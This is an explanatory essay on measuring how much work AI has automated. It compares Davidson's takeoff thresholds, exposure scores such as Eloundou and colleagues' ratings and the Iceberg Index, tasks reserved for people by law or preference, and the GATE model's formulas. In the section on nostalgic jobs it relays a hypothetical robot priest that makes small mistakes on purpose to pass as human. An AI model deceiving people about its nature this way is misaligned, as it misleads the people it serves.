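| Firms have switched | 26% | Anthropic, August 2026 | AI research and development at one company, rated from work records |
| Firms have switched | Under 1% | Davidson's revenue test, 2023 | All labour, by value |

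No two rows cover the same set of tasks, so subtracting one from another does not give the gap between possible and actual automation. Unlike Davidson's milestones, none of the rows measures what AI could readily automate across all cognitive tasks. The revenue test comes closest, but it measures actual use.

### Why the gap may widen or close

A new model can immediately raise the share of tasks that AI can do, but firms take longer to automate those tasks. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it was switched off for enterprise accounts until an administrator enabled it. Most of the delay comes after that, as firms connect the model to their data, test it and retrain staff. If models improve faster than firms can reorganise, the gap between possible and actual automation widens even while adoption grows quickly.

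Rapid progress in AI can also give a firm a good reason to delay automation that would already be profitable. Suppose a firm could spend $100,000 this year to install AI that saves $50,000 a year, recovering the cost in two years. If installing next year's AI will cost only $20,000, the firm would lose $50,000 in savings by waiting but spend $80,000 less on installation.

Rare mistakes can cancel a saving that looks secure. If AI saves $20 on each insurance claim but makes one error in a thousand that costs $30,000 to put right, the insurer loses $10 per claim on average. Who is liable for the error matters a great deal here, because the insurer might accept the AI if its supplier paid for the mistakes. Epoch AI's test had a small example of the same worry. While one agent was copying the article, its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled version to more than ten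 thousand subscribers. (Some tasks also face legal bars, which no saving can overcome.)

Automating one task tends to reveal another. Epoch AI's staff prepare for podcast interviews by writing questions. If AI wrote them better than the staff do, the hard part of the job would become asking good follow-up questions during the conversation. Someone who had defined the job as writing questions would have expected the job to disappear sooner than it would.

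Davidson expects the delays to vary by industry. AI research and chip manufacturing have fewer regulations and few customers who might distrust the technology, so firms there should switch sooner. Competition should shorten delays in strategically important fields. He also thinks stronger AI will face shorter delays than weaker AI, and that AI well beyond human ability might remove most of them, for example by managing its own introduction. Actual automation could therefore lag for years and then catch up suddenly.

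AI that operates ordinary software is an early form of this. A firm doesn't have to rebuild its systems for a model that can use the same screens and menus as its staff. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. An agent with the higher score can still get stuck on details such as footnotes.

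Easier installation raises both the share that AI can readily automate and the share that firms have automated. In the five-task example, record-keeping failed Davidson's test only because connecting the databases would take two years. If AI could connect them in six months, record-keeping would pass, and the share that AI could readily automate would rise from 20% to 35%, even though AI had become no better at keeping records.

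## Why exposure scores are not shares of tasks automated

Many well-known percentages about AI and work are exposure scores, which rate how much AI could affect a task or job. In 2023, Davidson estimated that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. The most widely used exposure ratings, published the same year, averaged 15%, 31% or 47% depending on the formula. A reader who mistook the 31% for the share of tasks automated would have concluded that takeoff had already begun.

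### How Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, rated the tasks and detailed work activities in O*NET. They asked whether a large language model could at least halve the time a person needs, without a drop in quality that the recipient would notice or care about. Each task went into one of four classes:

- **E0, no exposure:** The model saves less than half the time or makes the result worse. Tasks that need a lot of contact in person also go here.
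- **E1, direct exposure:** The model alone, used through something like ChatGPT, at least halves the time.
- **E2, exposure through software:** The model alone isn't enough, but someone could build software on top of it that would halve the time, such as a tool that searches a firm's own records.
- **E3, exposure through images:** The time saving depends on a system that can also read or create images. Eloundou and colleagues merge this class with E2 in their analysis.

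People and GPT-4 both did the rating. The researchers labelled the clearly physical activities themselves, and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI labelled the rest, along with some of the tasks. GPT-4 rated all 19,265 tasks. Eloundou and colleagues then combined the classes in three ways:

| Measure | Formula | Average task score, rated by people | Average task score, rated by GPT-4 | Workers in occupations that score over 50% |
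|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | E1 | 15% | 14% | 3% |
| β | E1 + half of E2 | 31% | 35% | 19% |
| ζ | E1 + E2 | 47% | 56% | 49% |

The two most quoted results use β. About 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed.

These figures are slightly misleading even as shares of exposed tasks, because β counts an E2 task as half a task. If every task in an occupation is E2, the occupation scores 50%, although a language model alone wouldn't halve the time any of them takes. An occupation reaches the 10% mark if a fifth of its tasks are E2 and the rest are E0.

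The figures are an even weaker guide to automation. If AI halves the time a task takes, a person still has to work for the remaining half. Eloundou and colleagues don't distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them, and they don't predict when firms will adopt it. They also count tasks instead of measuring working time.

A task can be rated as exposed without being automated. "GPTs are GPTs" rates prescribing allergy medication as E2 because a model can suggest diagnoses and write prescriptions, but it notes that a person still has to make the final decision. It also rates booking a restaurant table as E2, although ordinary software could already do it.

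The ratings are uncertain. People and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task belonged in E1 about 81% of the time, but each put only about 15% of tasks in that class, so random labels at the same rates would have agreed about 75% of the time. The correlation between the two sets of labels was 0.22, which implies that GPT-4 agreed with only about a third of people's E1 ratings. Agreement was higher on ζ, with a correlation of 0.65. The human raters also weren't drawn from the occupations concerned, and mostly didn't know which occupation an activity belonged to. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both an online merchant and a casino cashier.

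Mouchel and colleagues point out that the half weight on E2 is a choice that no data can settle. They rated the tasks again for the AI of 2026 and adjusted the results to fit observed use of Claude. This gave fewer exposed workers than the 2023 ratings give at the half weight, but more than the 2023 ratings give if only direct exposure counts. Whether exposure has risen since 2023 therefore depends partly on how much weight a task gets for software that nobody has built.

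### Other ways to score exposure

Other researchers have matched AI to work through abilities, patents or benchmark results:

| Score | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | What AI can do, and the abilities that O*NET lists for each occupation |
| Webb | The text of patents, and descriptions of workers' tasks |
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | Work activities, and a set of criteria for what suits machine learning |
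| Tolan and colleagues | Results on AI benchmarks, and 59 worker tasks, linked through 14 cognitive abilities |

These scores mostly rank work. Webb's runs from 1 to 100, and an occupation that scores near 50 is near the middle of the list. Some occupation would be there even if AI could do nothing. The suitability scores of Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock fall between 2.6 and 3.55 for all 750 occupations that Eloundou and colleagues compared, so reading them as percentages would make no sense.

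The scores agree only in part. Eloundou and colleagues found that most of the earlier measures they tested, taken together with pay, explain 60% to 72% of the variation in their own scores between occupations. Exposure was higher where Webb's software score or the suitability score was high, and lower in manual work. The abilities score of Felten, Raj and Seamans added little once the other measures were in the calculation. Much of the agreement probably comes from the difference between desk work and physical work, which almost any sensible method would pick up. (They left Tolan and colleagues' score out of the comparison.)

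### From exposed to automated

The five-task example shows how much can disappear between an exposure score and a share of tasks automated. Suppose raters put drafting (B) in E1, record-keeping (A) and analysis (C) in E2, and decisions (D) and attending to clients (E) in E0. Weighted by wages, α is 20%, β is 37.5% and ζ is 55%. To get from ζ to what AI has actually taken over, an analyst needs four more facts, which are invented here:

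| What the analyst counts | Share by wages |
|---|---|
| All of A, B and C, which AI could speed up with suitable software | 55% |
| Only A and B, because nobody has built the software for C | 35% |
| Only the time saved on A and B, which is half | 17.5% |
| Only the savings at firms where AI pays, which do 60% of this work | 10.5% |
| Only the savings at firms that have started using it, which is half of those | 5.25% |

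People still work on every task, so by the end-to-end rule the share automated is zero.

The first row also depends on the raters being right. They judged what AI could do from a written description of each task, usually without testing AI on the task. A description such as "prepare reports" leaves out who needs the report, where the data are and what happens if a number is wrong.

An exposure score isn't a reliable upper limit either, because it leaves out time savings of less than half. The 2023 rubric also describes a model that can take in about 2,000 words and has no information from the past year unless the user supplies it, so later AI can do tasks that raters reasonably put in E0 at the time. AI that takes over an E1 task completely also saves twice as much time as the rating requires.

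### Acemoglu's conversion

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) converts exposure ratings into a forecast of productivity over ten years. His calculation has three parts:

1. **Exposed work, 20%.** Acemoglu starts from a finer version of GPT-4's ratings, which gives the fraction of each task's activities that AI could affect as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. He sets every task at 50% or below to zero, combines the rest into occupations and weights the occupations by their wage bills. He treats the result as a share of GDP.
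2. **Work where AI will pay within ten years, 23% of that.** This is the share that Svanberg and colleagues found for computer vision, which Acemoglu extends to all exposed tasks. It leaves 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6% of GDP.
3. **Average cost saving, about 14.4%.** Experiments with ChatGPT for writing and an AI tool for customer service found that people worked 40% and 14% faster. These average 27%. Labour is only a little over half of the cost of the exposed work, so total costs fall by about 14.4%.

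By Hulten's theorem, productivity then rises by 0.046 × 0.144, or about 0.66% over the whole decade.

Even the 4.6% is not a share of tasks automated, because, as Acemoglu notes, the ratings and the experiments mix automation with help for people who keep doing the task. If AI saves 27% of the labour on 4.6% of work, it saves about 1.2% of all labour, a sixteenth of the exposed share he started with.

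Each number is open to dispute, and Acemoglu himself disputes some of them. He says extending the 23% from computer vision to language models is "not an innocuous step", but he has no better source. Svanberg and colleagues project that falling computing costs will make more automation profitable. Acemoglu leaves this out of his main estimate because cheaper chips don't lower the other costs of an AI system. This argument is weaker for general-purpose models.

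The exposed share is uncertain too. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework and also draws on the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, but it estimates that 40% of labour income is exposed, about twice Acemoglu's figure. Part of the gap may come from tasks rated at exactly 50%, which Penn Wharton counts and Acemoglu sets to zero. Many tasks could have that rating because the scale has only five values.

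Using 40% as the exposed share in Acemoglu's formula raises the productivity gain from 0.66% to about 1.3%. If using AI were also profitable for all of the exposed work, the gain would be about 5.8%. So the forecast depends more on how much of the exposed work is profitable to do with AI than on the disagreement about exposure.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes the broader criticism that the paper claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ways AI could affect it. Acemoglu accepts that new tasks could in principle raise productivity by more than cost savings do, but he excludes beneficial ones from his estimate. The criticism is right about how people should use the 0.66%. That figure estimates savings on existing work, based on experiments with early language models, and is little help in predicting the effects of AI that speeds up research or creates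 new products. Acemoglu calls his numbers suggestive and says accurate estimates of the exposed share and the cost savings are impossible.

### The Iceberg Index in the news

In November 2025, Fortune said in a headline that AI could already replace nearly 12% of the US workforce. CBS News made much the same claim in *AI can already do the work of 12% of America's workforce*. Both were reporting on the Iceberg Index, from researchers at MIT, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and other institutions.

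Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *The Iceberg Index*, matched more than 13,000 AI tools to the skills used in 923 occupations. They counted a skill as automatable if language models can use existing tools to perform the relevant tasks. They weighted the skills by wages and found that the automatable ones account for 11.7% of wage value, or about $1.2 trillion a year.

The index value of 11.7% is a share of wages attached to skills, not a share of workers. If everyone in an office spent 12% of their paid time using skills that AI tools cover, the index would be 12% for the office, but AI couldn't do anyone's whole job. Multiplying 11.7% by the 151 million workers in the model gives nearly 18 million, but the index doesn't support treating that as the number of people AI could replace.

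Chopra and colleagues state that the index measures technical exposure and doesn't predict job losses, adoption timing or net employment. They describe it as the maximum exposure, because it counts a skill once AI has demonstrated it in at least one setting and assumes the skill transfers to other occupations. The Fortune article also says the index isn't meant to forecast layoffs, but its headline obscures this. A more accurate headline would be "AI tools exist for skills worth about 12% of US wages."

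The mistake is easy to make because the researchers also describe the index as the wage value of skills that AI "can perform". Their check against real use doesn't cover the 11.7%, because it tested a narrower index of technology jobs, which comes to 2.2% of wages. They sorted US states into three groups by exposure on that narrower index and again by use of Claude, and 69% of states fell into the same group both times. Agreement on which states rank highest can't show that either 2.2% or 11.7% is the right size.

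### Tests against use and employment

The 2023 ratings predicted well which tasks people would use AI for. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* reports that Eloundou and colleagues had rated 97% of the tasks in its Claude usage data as at least partly exposed. E1 tasks accounted for 68% of use, although GPT-4 had rated only about 14% of tasks E1.

Predicting where people use AI is easier than predicting how much of the work it does. Anthropic therefore built a measure called observed exposure, which gives each task a score from 0 to 1:

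- A task scores zero unless Claude's records contain at least 100 work-related uses of it and its β rating is 0.5 or more.
- A task that passes scores 1 if the use is fully automated, 0.5 if people work alongside Claude, and something in between if the use is mixed.

Anthropic averages these scores over each occupation's working time. In computer and mathematical occupations, the 2023 ratings suggest that language models could speed up 94% of tasks. Observed exposure is 33% for that group and 75% for computer programmers. About 30% of US workers are in occupations that score zero.

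Observed exposure comes closer than β to measuring actual automation. But a task can get the same credit whether Claude does it 100 times or every time it needs doing, so the 33% doesn't mean that Claude does a third of the work.

The measure also can't fully test the 2023 ratings, because it uses them as a filter. If people started using Claude heavily for a task rated E0, that use still wouldn't count toward observed exposure. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of exposure and working conditions, rejects such hybrid scores as independent evidence of adoption for the same reason.

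Anthropic compared observed exposure with official job forecasts and with what has happened to jobs. Employment growth projected to 2034 was 0.6 percentage points lower for occupations that scored 10 points higher, while β alone showed no such relationship. Unemployment among the most exposed workers had not risen noticeably since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, though the method would probably miss a difference of less than about one percentage point. Workers aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation. That result is only just statistically significant, and some of these workers may have stayed in other jobs or returned to school.

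Some of these relationships may reflect who uses Claude. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) found that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude but 3.4% of US employment. Food preparation workers account for 0.7% of conversations and 8.8% of employment. A score built from conversations therefore rises when an occupation's workers start using Claude, even if AI's ability to do their work hasn't changed.

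Yin and Ogut estimated the effect of exposure on employment several times, changing only the source of the conversations. With Anthropic's earliest consumer data, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure went with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points. With its latest consumer data, the fall was 0.22 points, and with data from business customers, employment rose instead. When they reweighted the conversations to match the US workforce, the link between Anthropic's measure and projected job growth shrank by 45%. Reweighting corrects for which occupations use Claude, but it can't correct for which tasks workers in those occupations use it for.

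Exposure scores can still help researchers choose which tasks to test AI on, or which groups of workers to compare when they study hiring. They are a much better guide to which occupations are likely to change first than to how much of the work AI will take over.

Repeating the ratings could also show how AI's reach grows, provided the definitions stay the same. Mouchel and colleagues built their index so that others can update it and compare two editions task by task. Comparisons with 2023 are harder because their rubric treats web browsing and the use of office software as part of the basic AI system. Looking up recent facts and using them in a report needed extra software in 2023, so it counted as E2. It could now count as E1, which would double its β score even if nobody had handed the task over to AI.

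## Tasks reserved for people by preference, law or status

A reserved task is one that people keep for themselves by preference, law or status although a machine could do it, possibly better and more cheaply. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and today's programs play far better than any person, but spectators and sponsors still want to see people play each other. Anyone who forecasts 100% automation has to decide how to treat reserved tasks, because some may never be automated.

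### Four grounds for reserving a task

Tasks are reserved for people for at least four reasons. Customers may value the provider being human, as when a mourner wants comfort from someone who has also lost a parent. The law may require a person. The task may be a contest whose spectators want to know which person is best. Or someone may have to be answerable, so that a patient or a defendant has a person to blame or sue.

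The reasons for reserving tasks for people often overlap, but different events would end them. A preference ends when customers stop caring who does the work, and a legal requirement ends when lawmakers repeal it. Better machines don't threaten contests much, since people still race the 100 metres even though motorcycles are faster. The need for a person to be answerable for the work could end if people accepted a substitute, such as the AI's supplier or an insurer. A substitute works better for compensation than for punishment, because an insurer can pay for a wrong diagnosis but can't be imprisoned for it.

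The grounds seldom cover everything that a job involves:

| Job | Main grounds | What people keep | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priest | Preference | Hearing confession, sitting with the dying | Accounts, scheduling, perhaps drafts of sermons |
| Judge | Law, answerability | Deciding the case | Legal research, organising the evidence |
| Chess professional | Contest | Choosing every move in a game | Preparing for the next opponent |
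| Nurse | Law, preference | Clinical judgement, comforting patients | Reminders, appointments, routine records |
| Notary | Law, answerability | Watching someone sign, then signing and stamping the document | Spotting forged papers, keeping the register |

The whole task of playing a game is reserved for the chess professional, because getting even one move from a computer is cheating. Only the notary's presence and signature are reserved, but they make up most of an American notary's work. The judge's case is harder to settle. If a judge reads only an AI summary of the evidence, the judge still makes the decision, but the summary determines what the judge knows about the evidence.

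The share of work that AI can take over depends heavily on how much of a reserved task people must do themselves. Suppose the law reserves task D in the five-task example, making decisions, which takes ten hours and earns 30% of all wages. If a person has to do the whole task, AI can take over at most 70% of the work, weighted by wages. If AI can prepare the decisions and a person needs one hour to sign them, the limit is 97%. If the person also has to check the evidence, for a total of four hours, the limit is 88%.

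### What Americans would keep human

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 US adults to find out which objections to AI would remain if AI improved, as the school's AI Institute describes in *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Each person rated a sample from a list of 940 occupations twice, first for AI at the time and then for imagined AI that could outperform people at the job and cost less.

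Respondents supported automating 30% of occupations with AI as it was at the time, and 58% with better and cheaper AI. Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance is about performance and fades as AI improves. But respondents still opposed automating 12% of occupations because they found it morally repugnant, according to the study's abstract, which the blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reproduces.

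On a scale of repugnance from 1 to 7, clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86, administrative law judges 5.62 and athletes 5.52, while file clerks scored 2.17. Priests and judges are therefore close to the top, and professional chess players probably would be too if respondents saw them as they saw athletes.

If the 58% and the 12% don't overlap, the remaining 30% of occupations are in neither group. Respondents didn't support automating these jobs even with much better AI, but they didn't rule it out on principle either. The share of occupations that people would keep human could therefore be anywhere from 12% to 42%, depending on how many of these jobs people eventually accept automating.

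These figures are shares of occupations, not tasks. Friis and Riley gave every occupation equal weight, regardless of size, and respondents judged each job as a whole. Someone who finds an AI priest repugnant may not mind AI doing the parish accounts. If the off-limits occupations earned 12% of all wages and only half of their work needed a person, AI could still take over 94% of work, weighted by wages. The actual wage share could be higher or lower than 12%. Occupations that meet resistance tend to pay more than others, although childcare, near the top of the list, pays badly.

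The survey collected 23,570 ratings, ten per person but only about 25 per occupation, so its overall percentages are more reliable than any single occupation's score. It also polled the public rather than customers specifically. A person who has never seen a therapist can object to AI therapists, and that objection may affect the law but won't directly affect who buys therapy.

Other surveys also find that people want a person involved, though not necessarily one working without AI. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), respondents gave AI agents working alone an average trust rating of 3.02, compared with 3.41 for human workers and 3.43 for teams of people and AI. Respondents who trusted AI more also wanted more automation, by about half a point on a five-point scale for each extra point of trust. This suggests that much of the demand for a human comes from doubts about AI, although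 the survey can't show that raising trust would change anyone's mind.

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) found that workers felt positive about having AI agents automate 46.1% of their tasks, after being asked to consider job loss and reduced enjoyment. They were neutral about or opposed to automating the rest. Employers can automate a task despite workers' reluctance, unless workers win a contract or law that reserves it for people.

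All of these are stated preferences, and nobody had to pay for the human version. Friis and Riley also changed AI's quality and price together, so we can't tell from their results whether quality or price persuaded people.

### Laws that require a person

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several laws that keep people involved in particular decisions. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, one of them, the No Robo Bosses Act, applies from July 2027 to employers who rely primarily on an automated system to fire or discipline a worker. A person must corroborate the decision using the data behind it or other evidence, such as personnel records or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the system's output, the employer can't use it. This is less strict than the description in CBS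 News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*, which calls the law a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone.

The law therefore bans firing by AI alone but lets AI pick out the worker, assemble the case and recommend dismissal. A person must still check the AI's work, which could take a few minutes or several days. A forecaster would need to know how long the check takes to estimate how much work the law reserves for people.

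California's rule for arbitrators, whom the parties to a dispute choose to settle it outside court, is stricter. Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026) reports that from January 2027 they may not delegate "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI. Quebec's Superior Court had already annulled an award because the arbitrator had improperly delegated the decision to AI. Software could still organize an arbitrator's papers, but using it to weigh the evidence would probably break the California rule.

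The same California law forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to generative AI, but it doesn't settle what "delegate" means. Lawyers may use AI to draft a document for court, but they must disclose this and personally verify every citation. Mondaq's *The End Of “My AI Made Me Do It”* explains the law in terms of responsibility, since AI can produce polished legal work but can't be held responsible for it. On that reading, much of the drafting can be automated, but a lawyer must still check and sign the document.

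Whether a nursing task is reserved for people depends on whether it needs a licence. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) explains that clinics and hospitals in California may not use AI to perform, on its own, clinical functions that the law reserves for licensed staff. They also may not have AI instruct an unlicensed assistant to perform them. Without the second rule, a hospital could replace a nurse's judgement with AI and hire someone cheaper to carry out the instructions. The law still allows AI to book appointments and send reminders.

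Some laws require only that a person be available. Another California law requires large businesses to make a good-faith effort to connect customers who ask for a human agent to one within 15 minutes during business hours, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026). If 5% of customers ask, AI could handle the other 95% of enquiries. The staff kept available for the 5% may spend part of the day waiting, so they could account for more than 5% of paid hours.

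Laws like these can change quickly. Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports that Newsom vetoed an earlier No Robo Bosses Act, partly because he thought its rules were too broad. He signed the new one less than a year later. The vetoed bill would also have covered hiring, promotions and job assignments. California law has recently moved towards reserving more decisions for people, even as AI has improved.

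That could reverse if AI came to make better decisions than people do. Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* describes the new law's purpose as preventing abuses. If automated decisions proved fairer than managers' decisions, that purpose could become a reason to repeal the law.

### Whether people would go on preferring people

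In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022), Korinek and Juelfs use "nostalgic jobs" to mean jobs that people get because they are human, even though machines could do them better and more cheaply. Their examples are priests, judges and lawmakers. They argue that such jobs will last only if customers can tell people from machines, keep preferring people, and have enough income to pay them.

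Customers may not always be able to tell whether a person or a machine is serving them. Korinek and Juelfs imagine a robot priest that understands people better than a human priest does and makes small mistakes on purpose to avoid detection. For now, this deception would be much easier by letter or telephone than at a bedside. Disclosure laws help, and California's customer service law forbids large businesses from passing off a chatbot as a person. But if the deception works, AI has taken over the task, even if the customer would have preferred a person.

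A fall in the price of AI can also lead people to switch to it even if their preference for a person is as strong as before. Suppose a client pays $120 for a session with a human therapist and would pay up to $50 extra to have a person instead of an equally good AI. If a session with the AI costs $100, the client stays with the therapist, because the difference is only $20. If the AI's price falls to $60, the difference is $60 and the client switches.

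This effect is limited because the client can never save more than the $120 that the therapist charges. A client who thinks a human therapist is worth an extra $150 will not switch on price alone. But the same client might switch for better quality, for example if AI treatment worked in half the time, and might feel obliged to if the patient were a child.

How long a preference lasts probably depends on whether people value the process or only the result. Every till once had a friendly cashier, but many shoppers now use self-checkouts because they cared more about getting their groceries than about the conversation. A dying person who wants company, however, may want somebody who shares their sadness as well as recognising it. Software can already recognise sadness and respond to it, but better software won't give this person what they want unless it can also feel something.

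Moral objections divide in a similar way. Some people want human judges because they expect human judgments to be more accurate or easier to explain. Korinek and Juelfs reply that well-designed artificial judges might be more accurate and more humane, without the bias and inconsistency of human courts. Other people believe that only a fellow human being has the standing to pass judgment on a person, which this reply doesn't address. If they are consistent, they would keep human judges however well the machines performed. That position becomes much harder to hold if human judges would send many more innocent people to prison than machines would.

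Friis and Riley's 12% is some evidence that people hold principles of this second kind. But their respondents only imagined the better AI, and it is easy to refuse a hypothetical benefit. Tastes could also change in the opposite direction, and audiences could come to value some music because a machine composed it.

Even lasting preferences don't guarantee that people could live on this work. Korinek and Juelfs describe an economy that needs one worker to switch on the machines every morning. The share of tasks automated there would stay below 100%, but with everyone else competing for the job, the wage could fall below the cost of staying alive. Priests and judges could face the same problem if there are too few nostalgic jobs.

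People might also keep working because they like it. Korinek and Juelfs think some would work for structure or purpose even if their market wage fell to zero, provided they had another income. Work at a zero wage would add nothing to the human share of tasks when tasks are weighted by wages, but could add a lot when they are weighted by hours.

### Status goods

Status goods are worth having partly because other people can't have them. A world championship has only one final, so as spectators get richer, they can spend more and more on its seats and players. Some people conclude that there will always be demand for human work, because spending on status has no natural limit.

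Spending on people could stay high even if status played no part. Suppose that people reserve 12% of tasks, that all tasks are equally important, and that AI does 100 times as much of each remaining task as people do of each reserved one. The 12% is borrowed from Friis and Riley, although theirs is a share of occupations. With Davidson's ρ of −0.5, the reserved tasks would receive 58% of all spending. The share automated would then be 88% by base-year weights but only 42% by current weights. Competition for status could push the current-weight share even lower.

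Yet much of the money spent on status goes to the owners of old paintings or land with a sea view, rather than paying for anyone's work. The money that does pay for work can go to very few people. If spending on a chess tournament with 14 players rises tenfold, the same 14 players compete for ten times the money. Their weight by current wages rises tenfold, while their hours stay the same. Spending on status goods could therefore grow without limit and still leave most people without work.

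### Three ways to count reserved tasks

A forecaster can keep reserved tasks in the set but never count them as automated, in which case the share can't reach 100%. A forecaster can also leave them out, so that 100% covers only the tasks people allow AI to do, or count them as automated once a machine could do them, whether or not it is allowed to. The table applies each rule to the five-task example, weighted by wages, assuming the law reserves decisions (task D) for people.

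| What AI is able to do | D stays in the set but never counts as automated | D leaves the set | D counts once AI could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 21% | 15% |
| A, B and C | 55% | 79% | 55% |
| All five tasks | 70% | 100% | 100% |

Keeping reserved tasks in the set suits a forecast of how much work people will have left. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's 40.2% excludes tasks with professional or legal barriers from the numerator but keeps them in the denominator, which is all working time.

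Removing reserved tasks from the total makes the share depend on the law. If AI can do only record-keeping (task A), a new law that reserves decisions for people raises the share from 15% to 21% without any change in the AI. That is past the 20% mark where Davidson's takeoff starts. Two states could report different shares for the same work done with the same software.

Counting the tasks a machine could do avoids this problem and is the best way to measure AI's abilities. It also fits Korinek and Juelfs's account, in which people keep nostalgic jobs even when machines can be perfect substitutes for human labour. On this count, a share of 100% does not show whether anyone still has work.

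Davidson's wording is ambiguous about whether reserved tasks count as automatable. AI could "perform" a judge's task as soon as it was good enough, but could "readily" automate it only if organisations could profitably switch within a year. A church can't profit from an AI priest whom its members refuse to hear, and a court can't lawfully install an AI judge while the law requires a human one. Taken literally, the second test would make 100% impossible for as long as people reserved any cognitive task.

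His model implies the more generous reading, because it calculates the share from effective compute alone, so legal restrictions cannot lower it. He also describes AI at the 100% mark as able to replace all human cognitive output. The best interpretation is therefore that reserved tasks count once AI could do them, and that "readily" covers the cost and effort of switching but not a refusal to switch.

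*GATE* does not model laws that protect lawyers or judges from automation either, and its simple treatment of demand leaves out differences in what people prefer. As it stands, full automation in GATE includes the work of lawyers, judges and clergy. Epoch AI says users could extend the model to study labour market regulation.

Even the generous reading depends on how the list describes a task. Machines could already do a chess professional's task in the 1990s if it is described as finding strong moves, but if it is described as showing what a person can do against another person, no machine can do it, and the percentage automated can never reach 100%.

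## How each definition changes a takeoff model's output

A takeoff model uses the share of tasks automated to set the dates when takeoff starts and ends, and to determine how much AI speeds up production and research in between. Some changes of definition therefore only move a date, while others change the simulated economy.

### From a share to output

The limits that Davidson sets on output after AI automates a fraction x of tasks, 1/(1 − x) and its cube, both follow from the CES formula. Suppose all tasks are equally important and people do one unit of each, so output is 1. AI takes over a fraction x of the tasks and does N units of each. The workers move to the remaining tasks, which now get 1/(1 − x) units each. Output becomes

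Y = [x · N^ρ + (1 − x) · (1/(1 − x))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

If AI does only as much of each of its tasks as people do of each of theirs, N is also 1/(1 − x), and the formula reduces to Y = 1/(1 − x). If the supply of AI is unlimited, N^ρ falls to zero because ρ is negative. That leaves

Y = [(1 − x)^(1−ρ)]^(1/ρ) = (1/(1 − x))^(1 − 1/ρ)

With Davidson's ρ of −0.5, the exponent is 3. One of the three factors of 1/(1 − x) comes from workers moving to tasks AI can't do, and the other two from unlimited AI. Automating 20% of tasks can therefore at most double output, while automating 75% can multiply it by up to 64.

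If the workers can't move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks still gets only one unit of work, and the ceiling is the square of 1/(1 − x) instead of the cube.

*GATE* can be run with or without workers moving freely from automated tasks to the remaining ones. It combines the work of people and AI into one total, the labour composite. If AI automates half of the tasks and the substitution parameter ρ is −0.5, the composite can grow at most eightfold with free movement and fourfold without it. *GATE*'s default ρ is −0.65, which lowers these limits to 5.8 and 2.9.

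In GATE, output grows less than the composite because it also depends on capital. By default, the model raises the composite to the power 0.65. With capital held fixed, automating half of tasks therefore multiplies output by at most 3.1 with free movement and at most 2 without it.

Capital limits output in Davidson's full model too. His "wild guess" in the Open Philanthropy report is that automating every cognitive task, with unlimited AI but no additional capital, would raise GDP about sixfold. In a footnote to the longer *Takeoff speeds report*, he gives about fourfold. Both are lower than the eightfold ceiling the simple formula gives for automating only half of tasks, so a short-run GDP forecast is less sensitive to the share of tasks automated than the formula suggests. Davidson guesses that unlimited AI could speed up chip research much more, by about a hundredfold.

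### From effective compute to a share

Davidson's effective FLOP gap runs from 10^32 FLOP for automating 20% of cognitive tasks to 10^36 for automating all of them. If human investment alone raises effective compute by half an order of magnitude a year, crossing these four orders of magnitude takes eight years.

GATE uses a similar curve but starts it at 10%, the share of tasks it treats as already automated. The share stays there until effective compute passes a threshold, then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, reaching 100% at 10^36.5 FLOP. With the default settings, the rise spans about 5.9 orders of magnitude of compute.

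GATE is inconsistent about where this gap begins. Its automation formula starts the rise at 10%, but the formula in its appendix measures the gap from 20%, and a footnote allows either reading. If the 5.9 orders of magnitude start at 10%, the distance from 20% to 100% is only 5.3. At half an order of magnitude a year, takeoff then lasts about 10.6 years, compared with about 11.9 if the gap starts at 20%.

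The two models also have different tests for what AI can do. GATE lets an AI system make up for too little training by using more computing when it runs, such as by thinking longer. At the default settings, this can replace about 2.5 orders of magnitude of training. If a task counted only when AI could do it without the extra thinking, takeoff would start and end about five years later at the same pace, but its length would not change.

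### One AI with three shares

The five-task example shows what happens when a forecaster feeds different weights into the same model. AI has automated only record-keeping (task A).

| Weight | Share automated | Highest possible output | Years to 100% without feedback | Years to 100% with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 15% | 1.6 times | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Count | 20% | 2.0 times | 8 | 3.2 |
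| Hours | 30% | 2.9 times | 7 | 2.5 |

The column without feedback spreads Davidson's eight years evenly over the 80 percentage points from 20% to 100%, or 10 points a year. This constant rate is a simplification, and the calculations also apply it below 20%.

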